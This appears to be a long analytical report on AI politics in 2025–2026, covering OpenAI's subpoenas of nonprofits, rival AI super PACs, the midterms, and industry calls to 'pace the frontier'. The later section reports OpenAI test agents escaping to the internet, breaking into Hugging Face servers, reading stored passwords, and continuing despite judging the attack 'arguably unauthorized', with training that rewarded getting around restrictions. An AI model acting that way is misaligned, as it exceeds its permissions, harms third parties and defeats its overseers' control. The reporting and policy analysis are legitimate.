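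The charge that Anthropic caused the wave of state bills is weaker. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and many dealt with deepfakes, chatbots or automated decisions, which had little to do with Anthropic's campaign. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. As Tran and colleagues argue, a company's support for a rule proves little when the public wants the rule too. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had his own conflict of interest and needed White House ethics waivers to work on AI policy.

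### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the same month Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which had sponsored SB 1047, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was paying or directing its critics, and it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

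It was fair to ask the Future of Life Institute about Musk's money, since it had received millions from him. Encode and the Midas Project said he had never funded them. But OpenAI asked for much more than financial records. Calvin said it had demanded his private messages about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist and congressional office he had spoken to about its restructuring.

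Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that Encode had chosen to get involved. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly disagreed with his employer and wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI's legal demands are some of the clearest evidence for the crowding-out claim. OpenAI can answer such a demand with lawyers it already employs, while a group with two or three staff has to find a lawyer, search years of messages and stop its other work. A journalist's source may also talk less freely after learning that OpenAI has asked for the correspondence. The demands put pressure on critics focused on extinction and also on groups with other concerns, such as Ekō, which campaigns against corporate power. They didn't silence Calvin or Johnston, whose complaints got more attention than their research usually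 did.

### Two networks of political committees

The AI industry had begun to prepare for the November 2026 congressional elections by August 2025, when the super PAC Leading the Future started. The group wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) described it as an attempt to quash the debate over whether AI might overpower humanity. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among the other main donors.

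Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First later that year to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

The two networks chose different legal forms. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and may not coordinate its advertising with a candidate. Public First Action is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such an organisation may not make politics its main activity, but it can give to super PACs and doesn't have to name its own donors.

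The table follows a single dollar through each network.

| | From Ben Horowitz | From an unnamed donor | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stop** | Leading the Future, which reports him as a donor | Public First Action, which doesn't name the donor | Public First Action; Anthropic announced the gift itself |
| **Second stop** | Think Big, for Democratic races, or American Mission, for Republican ones | Jobs and Democracy, for Democratic races, or Defending Our Values, for Republican ones, sometimes through a third super PAC | None; Anthropic forbids its use in federal elections |
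| **What it buys** | Election advertising, mostly through companies registered in Delaware | Election advertising | Work outside federal elections, such as advertising about policy |
| **What the public can't see** | Which firms made the advertisements | Who gave the dollar | Exactly how the group spent it |

Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on election money, filed a complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of sending more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations were registered on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses. By late October more than $30 million had gone through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

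Public First hides who funds it, which is the more important fact. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in spring 2026 that at least $5.5 million of Public First's election money came from donors it didn't name, because Anthropic's gift couldn't legally have been the source. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs by the end of October. By the same reasoning, all of that came from other donors if Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition.

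Anthropic's condition also limits election spending less than it appears to, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for staff, polls and policy advertising can spend its other donors' money on elections.

Transformer found the secrecy ironic, because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its first priority for AI companies. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he mainly wanted to counteract Leading the Future. Transformer's criticism deserves some weight because staff at its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, have donated to some of the same candidates.

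Leading the Future isn't completely open either, because it has its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, although that group doesn't pay for the network's election advertising. The Brockmans donated as individuals, which let OpenAI say it was staying out of the elections while its president was one of the largest donors.

### Gifts from company staff

AI company employees gave less than the super PACs spent, but candidates could use the employees' donations more freely. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that federal filings up to the end of March 2026 showed 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on AI safety.

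The average Anthropic donor gave more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The median was only $6,500, because a few large donors raised the average. The three largest gave about a third of the total.

US law limits a person to donating $3,500 per candidate in a primary and another $3,500 in the general election, so no single donor can finance a campaign through direct donations. But candidates control how this money is spent and can use it to hire staff or organise rallies, while a super PAC has to guess what would help. Donations from Anthropic's employees were unusually concentrated. Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, received $186,000 from them, and Scott Wiener, the Californian state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, received more than $110,000. Employees gave another $119,019 to AnthroPAC, a committee that Anthropic set up in April.

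Staff at Google and SpaceX gave millions in 2024, but those companies have far more employees than Anthropic, and their donors focused less closely on candidates known for regulating the donors' own industry. An Anthropic spokesperson said that employees donate as private citizens. Many of them own shares in the company, but strict rules could raise or lower the shares' value, so the filings don't show whether self-interest played a part.

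### What the advertisements were about

The networks spent much of their money on advertisements that didn't mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks adapted them to each party's voters. Leading the Future funded one video that praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams for fighting Trump's movement, and another that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs did the same with a Democrat and a Republican in Texas. The Associated Press found a similar pattern in television ads and leaflets during the Illinois primaries, where committees from the AI and crypto industries mostly promised to resist Trump (Fortune (2026)).

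Leaving AI out of its advertisements makes sense for a committee that wants a member of Congress's gratitude more than a public debate. Polls showed widespread distrust of AI in both parties, so an advertisement that mentioned AI might have hurt the candidate.

Build American AI talked about AI and presented China as the danger. It launched in October 2025 with plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favour of federal rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It also paid for promotion that viewers could easily have mistaken for a stranger's own opinion. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* describes offers of $5,000 for a TikTok video. In the sample texts, creators were to say they had just learned how hard China was trying to win in AI, and that it might obtain their children's data.

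Voters heard about AI's harms mainly from candidates. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at a cost of about $60 million. It counted only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common ads connected data centres with the cost of living, or the companies with corruption in Washington. Some were about children's safety or insurers that use AI to refuse treatment, and a few warned of AI's dangers in general. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running these ads, so it had a reason to count generously. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thought that anger about data centres had influenced important races.

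So the industry's own networks raised neither existential risk nor near-term harms with most voters, while many candidates raised near-term harms. These weren't always the harms that AI ethics researchers study, and electricity bills came up far more than biased software. Three years of extinction warnings had clearly not used up the public's interest in how AI was affecting them now, contrary to a strong form of the distraction claim. A weaker form could still be true, and nobody has sorted the year's advertisements by type of risk.

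### The Bores race

Bores was Leading the Future's first target. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which, like SB 53, regulates large AI developers. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and a donor to the network, had called him a "random legislator in New York state" who wanted to slow the industry down (Common Dreams).

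Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked his AI law, the RAISE Act. Others did not discuss the law and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, because the company supplies software to the immigration police. Lonsdale was therefore helping to pay for a campaign that used his own company's reputation against a former employee.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Three AI-focused committees together spent nearly $19 million supporting him, including about $15 million from Public First, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The two sides' combined total of about $27 million is roughly a third of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all congressional races in the two-year cycle, by the count Stan uses.

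Bores came a close second in June. Leading the Future had wanted him to lose, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation. It also can't show what effect the money had. Bores lost with more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but he might have finished much lower without any of it. He told The Intercept that the fight had raised the profile of the issue.

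Leading the Future spent heavily, but if it wanted to frighten other legislators, the results were mixed. In Utah the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate seat after attacking AI super PACs, although the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

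### The results in November

After June both networks avoided most of the close contests. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He ended up supporting 17 candidates for Congress.

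NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| **Candidates for Congress supported** | 48 | 17 |
| **Elected** | 41, with two races undecided at the time | 10 |
| **Best-known success** | The defeat of Bores | The election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel |
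| **Best-known failure** | Darline Graham in South Carolina | Bores |

The networks' spending totals differ from the $79 million in Stan's article because the article covers only super PACs' spending on congressional seats. The totals include other spending, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Much of Public First's $63 million probably went to work outside federal elections, and Anthropic's $40 million could have paid for that work.

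Leading the Future's success rate of 85% is also a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won without help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same pattern at Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Across both industries, most of the money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

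The most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Graham, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, so the national swing to the Democrats explains much of the result. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

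Of these results, Rutinel's election bears most directly on the distraction claim. He helped write Colorado's 2024 AI law, which addresses discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and housing. Public First, with money from people who fear catastrophe, helped send him to Congress. In this race, at least, that money supported a politician known for the other camp's cause.

It is too early to conclude that the industry lost. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so a network content with no law needs only enough allies there to block one. But it can't rely on all its allies. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, now calls for federal guardrails, and Byron Donalds, whom it helped become governor of Florida, came out in favour of state rules. In November the Democratic National Committee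 told presidential candidates that they must object to certain advertisements from super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups to take part in its debates (Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*).

### What a divided industry means for the amplification claim

The elections make it hard to believe the amplification claim in its usual form, which treats the companies as a group that profits from talk of extinction. Brockman and Andreessen, who own large stakes in AI, financed a network that set out to quash the debate about AI overpowering humanity. As with Meta and Cohere in 2023, the most likely explanation is that they expect the debate to lead to rules that cost them money. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, gave them some reason to worry in his victory speech when he attacked technology billionaires for building bunkers while warning that their AI could cause extinction.

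The narrower claim that the warnings help Anthropic still stands. Molly White told NPR that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Her tracker at Citation Needed notes the suspicion that Anthropic promotes policies that would benefit its business. Anthropic's defenders can point to the $40 million it gave away and the hostility it drew from the White House. But $40 million is less than 1% of what Anthropic was earning in a year even in late 2025, so the company could have given it sincerely or as a cheap investment.

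Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes a version of the crowding-out claim that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups on both sides, and argues that such sums drown out academics and ordinary voters. Voters do not seem to have been drowned out in November, but researchers are in a worse position. Those who criticise both networks have no super PAC, and a new member of Congress who wants advice on AI will already know the people who paid for the advertisements.

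The AI safety community has its own problem, because its best-funded political organisation, Public First, gets much of its money from the frontier developer Anthropic and won't name most of its other donors. So far this has caused little visible conflict, since Anthropic and most safety researchers have wanted similar laws. The test will be a bill that the researchers want and Anthropic opposes, such as one that forces the company to delay a model. If Public First then campaigns against Anthropic, it will show its independence but lose its largest known donor.

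## Calls from inside AI companies to slow down, July to December 2026

During a hacking test in July 2026, the OpenAI agents that METR later investigated found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the right answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found the answers, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group carried on.

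Before the Hugging Face breach, warnings that humans might lose control of AI were mostly forecasts. The breach had an actual victim, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the damage included 41 servers on which the agents had run their own code. The incident is weak evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test and people stopped them. But critics who want to focus on harms that have already happened now have to include loss of control.

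The incident was also an ordinary failure of supervision. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and adds that other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. That may well be right, but it also shifts attention from OpenAI's mistakes to its competitors and the technology in general.

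### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it. The signers wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They also wrote that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

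The statement's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they don't want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which called for much less than the 2023 pause letter.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Senior signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Laura Weidinger of Google, known for her research on the social harms of language models, also signed. According to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and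 DeepMind.

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers thought a bridge might well collapse, nobody would let them open their joint statement with how much the bridge could improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Such an agreement could cause legal trouble, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties. The legal risk gives the companies a practical reason to want the government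 involved, and it gives some support to critics who call the idea a cartel.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon was among the July signers. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and X counted more than 100 million views of his post about it within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Both had given similar warnings.

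Coxon's claims were narrower than the reaction suggests. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no stake in raising the company's value, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

Lichtenberg attributes the size of the reaction to the public having turned against data centres in February and March 2026, mainly over local construction and electricity bills. He thinks people who already distrusted the industry were ready to believe the worst about it. He adds that opinions can spread simply because people keep hearing them, whether or not they are true, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg infers this from the timing and doesn't test it. If he is right, a near-term grievance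 helped the extinction warning get attention, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim would lead people to expect.

Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, his plan starts with independent reviewers inside the companies, followed by shared safety standards within democratic countries and then global agreements. The plan also includes strict limits on exporting AI chips. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him the same weekend.

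Trump rejected a slowdown, and his officials blamed effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

### Pauses and the White House accord

Some companies slowed parts of their work. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and put off releasing its next model, Astra. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real systems during tests, paused some outside evaluations and riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September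 after further incidents. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions.

These delays cost money, but some were short. OpenAI, for example, began releasing the first Astra model on 3 September. The companies also had selfish reasons to pause, since OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own systems and read 956 stored passwords and other secrets.

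On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, and NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The first step of Amodei's plan progressed further than the others that autumn because OpenAI reached agreements with outside evaluators in November. The later steps depend on rivals and foreign governments.

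### The Stanford Review's investigation

On 29 October The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987, published what it called evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown by using the break-in, the July statement and Coxon's resignation. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who has long wanted to build human-level AI, had made a similar charge about Coxon in September in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*.

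The table compares the links with what other sources add.

| Person or group | Link to effective altruism or Anthropic | What other sources add |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Encode names both on its website, along with the Archewell and Heising-Simons foundations and others. It refuses money from companies and from executives at top AI companies |
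| Guidelight AI Standards | Its leaders' earlier jobs and political gifts; no grant to Guidelight itself | Page Hedley worked at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, well after FTX, a past donor to Longview, had collapsed |
| METR and Redwood Research | Staff with past jobs in the movement; Redwood's grants from Coefficient Giving and others | METR accepts gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. OpenAI asked both groups to investigate, according to Fortune |
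| Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | Anthropic is among the top two contributors to each | US law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so such money has to come from employees or a company's political committee |
| Jacob Coxon | A $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, according to Goertzel | Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because he couldn't find the original record |

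Most of the funding links are real, and several of these people know each other well, but the Review gets some other things wrong. It says employees of every American frontier laboratory signed a call to slow down, but the statement did not call for a slowdown, and Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. It also says Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which he helped found but Max Tegmark heads. And it connects Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to Anthropic through his gift to a super PAC that gets most of its money from Public First. Anthropic also gives to Public First, but on a condition that rules out passing its money to the super PAC.

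The best evidence of planning is the timing of the response to Coxon's announcement. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's Nathan Calvin and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Both probably knew in advance. People who resign in protest often arrange an interview first, and Coxon may have had help from friends who wanted the same laws.

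This is a plan for one news story. To support its larger claim, the Review would need to show a connection between the July statement, METR's report, the resignation and Amodei's essay, such as shared drafts, an agreed timetable or a grant for the campaign. It offers only the order of events and implies that each prepared the way for the next. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood were helping with the investigation. OpenAI was not then part of the movement, and it decided which dates they would cover. It had also subpoenaed Encode less than a year before it endorsed a statement that Encode had helped organise.

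Coxon's post had 175 million views by the Review's count, about 29 times as many as Leike's. The network alone also can't explain this difference, because the same donors were funding much the same organisations in 2024.

Malone and Malone, who oppose this kind of AI regulation, make a stronger argument that doesn't assume a conspiracy. They write that people can sincerely hold the same view while the same donors fund and train them, until a philosophical argument begins to look like an independent scientific consensus. Because of this selection effect, a senator who hears from Encode, METR and Redwood shouldn't treat their policy advice as three unrelated opinions. But METR's funding is no reason to doubt that the agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both say they did.

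### Advertising, or a bid for favourable rules

Opponents of the slowdown think the companies want protection from competition. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, accuses Amodei of trying to build a cartel of leading companies that got ahead under loose rules and would make it too expensive for others to follow. It reports that Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest companies were begging the government to regulate them.

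Anthropic would gain from some of its own proposals. Limits on chip exports hold back Chinese competitors, and a coordinated slowdown would let it pause without losing customers to a faster rival. Anthropic did not sign an industry letter that summer defending open-weights models, which anyone may download and run. According to Willison, it published its own position three days later, denying that it had ever asked for a ban on such models but calling for a crackdown on "distillation", the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's products even if it did not improve safety.

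The idea that the warnings are advertising fits the events less well. By late July the government had already made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, because of what the models could do. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the break-in, and California's followed. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, when delayed products and investigations are especially unwelcome. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was less shocked by the resignation itself than by the fact that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon. Such a statement may well make customers and legislators trust the company less.

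Mowshowitz also argues against the marketing theory in another way. He says companies, Anthropic in particular, discourage current staff from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, which would make no sense if such talk sold the product. His evidence is that interviews published by Palisade Research, a safety group, feature mostly former employees. This is weak evidence, and Hubinger and two colleagues publicly backed Coxon while working at Anthropic. In Mowshowitz's favor, 267 of the first 1,134 signers of the July statement stayed anonymous even though two of the companies endorsed it, but some probably wanted privacy rather than protection from their employer. A company can also benefit from its chief executive's warning while preferring that nobody else give an unscripted one, so discouraging staff doesn't rule out the marketing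 theory.

So the marketing theory explains little of what happened after July. The charge that Anthropic wants rules that benefit the company is much harder to dismiss, because several of its proposals would reduce both risk and competition.

### Ethics critics and the polls

Critics who want attention for near-term harms kept objecting that autumn. Emily Bender complained about who gets treated as an expert. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) made a comparison with drones. Aviation experts spent years studying whether drones would hit passenger jets or fall on people. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the money for that research had gone instead to young eccentrics worried about superintelligent dogs who grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

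The comparison is funny but has become less apt. Researchers who study how agents escape test environments are now examining something that has happened, as aviation experts do after a crash. Greenwood's imagined budget, which gives almost everything to the eccentrics, also differs from the real one, since coalitions such as Humanity AI have promised large sums for present concerns. Greenwood's question about expertise still applies, because few people who advise on AI disasters have a record of regulating anything.

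The polls suggest that many people worry about both kinds of risk. The pollster David Shor published three of the results below.

| Poll | What people assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Shor | Whether AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival" | 64% said very or somewhat likely |
| Shor | Whether AI will cause widespread job loss in the next five to ten years | 80% said very or somewhat likely |
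| Shor | Which issues matter most | AI came 22nd of 39, about level with crime |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether it is "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" | 64% said no |

The wording makes the extinction figures look more dramatic than they are. Calling it "somewhat likely" that AI "could" pose a threat commits a person to very little, and a "moderate" risk might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Another widely shared result is that nearly eight in ten Americans favour slowing or stopping AI, but this combines two very different policies. Mowshowitz quotes it from a post by the betting site Polymarket, which didn't name the pollster or give the question.

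The ranking is more informative because it compares AI with other issues. Shor found that AI had gained as much importance in one week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd. Even after weeks of talk about extinction, more people expected AI to cause job losses than to threaten human survival.

### Hearings and bills after July

Congress reacted within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July, Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. After Coxon's resignation, Ted Cruz, who had once complained about RAND's influence on Biden's order, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, told the magazine Intelligencer that about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one.

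That autumn a Senate subcommittee held a hearing of about two and a half hours on rogue AI agents. Three of the five witnesses came from the AI safety community: METR's president, the head of Apollo Research and Kokotajlo. The others were a cybersecurity expert and Paul Ohm, a law professor known for his privacy work. One sympathetic observer, whose account Mowshowitz reproduces, reported that every senator wanted new legislation and much stricter liability for developers. DAIR had also demanded stricter liability in 2023. Depending on how Congress writes the law, it could help people harmed by a chatbot as well as companies attacked by an agent.

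The number of hearings is fixed, so they are where existential risk could most easily crowd out near-term harms. But this hearing took place under the Senate's homeland security committee, which would more likely have spent the time on another security threat than on biased hiring software. Other politicians were working on present harms over the same months. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict data centres during the summer, and candidates advertised mostly about costs and corruption. Encode itself works on both kinds of risk. It lobbied for the federal law against deepfake pornography, and its *Our values and priorities* lists children's online safety alongside preventing catastrophe.

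A better test would be to compare the autumn 2025 and autumn 2026 calendars of the congressional committees that deal with consumer protection, because they have to divide their time among chatbots, children's safety and frontier models. The comparison would have to account for Congress meeting less in the weeks before an election.
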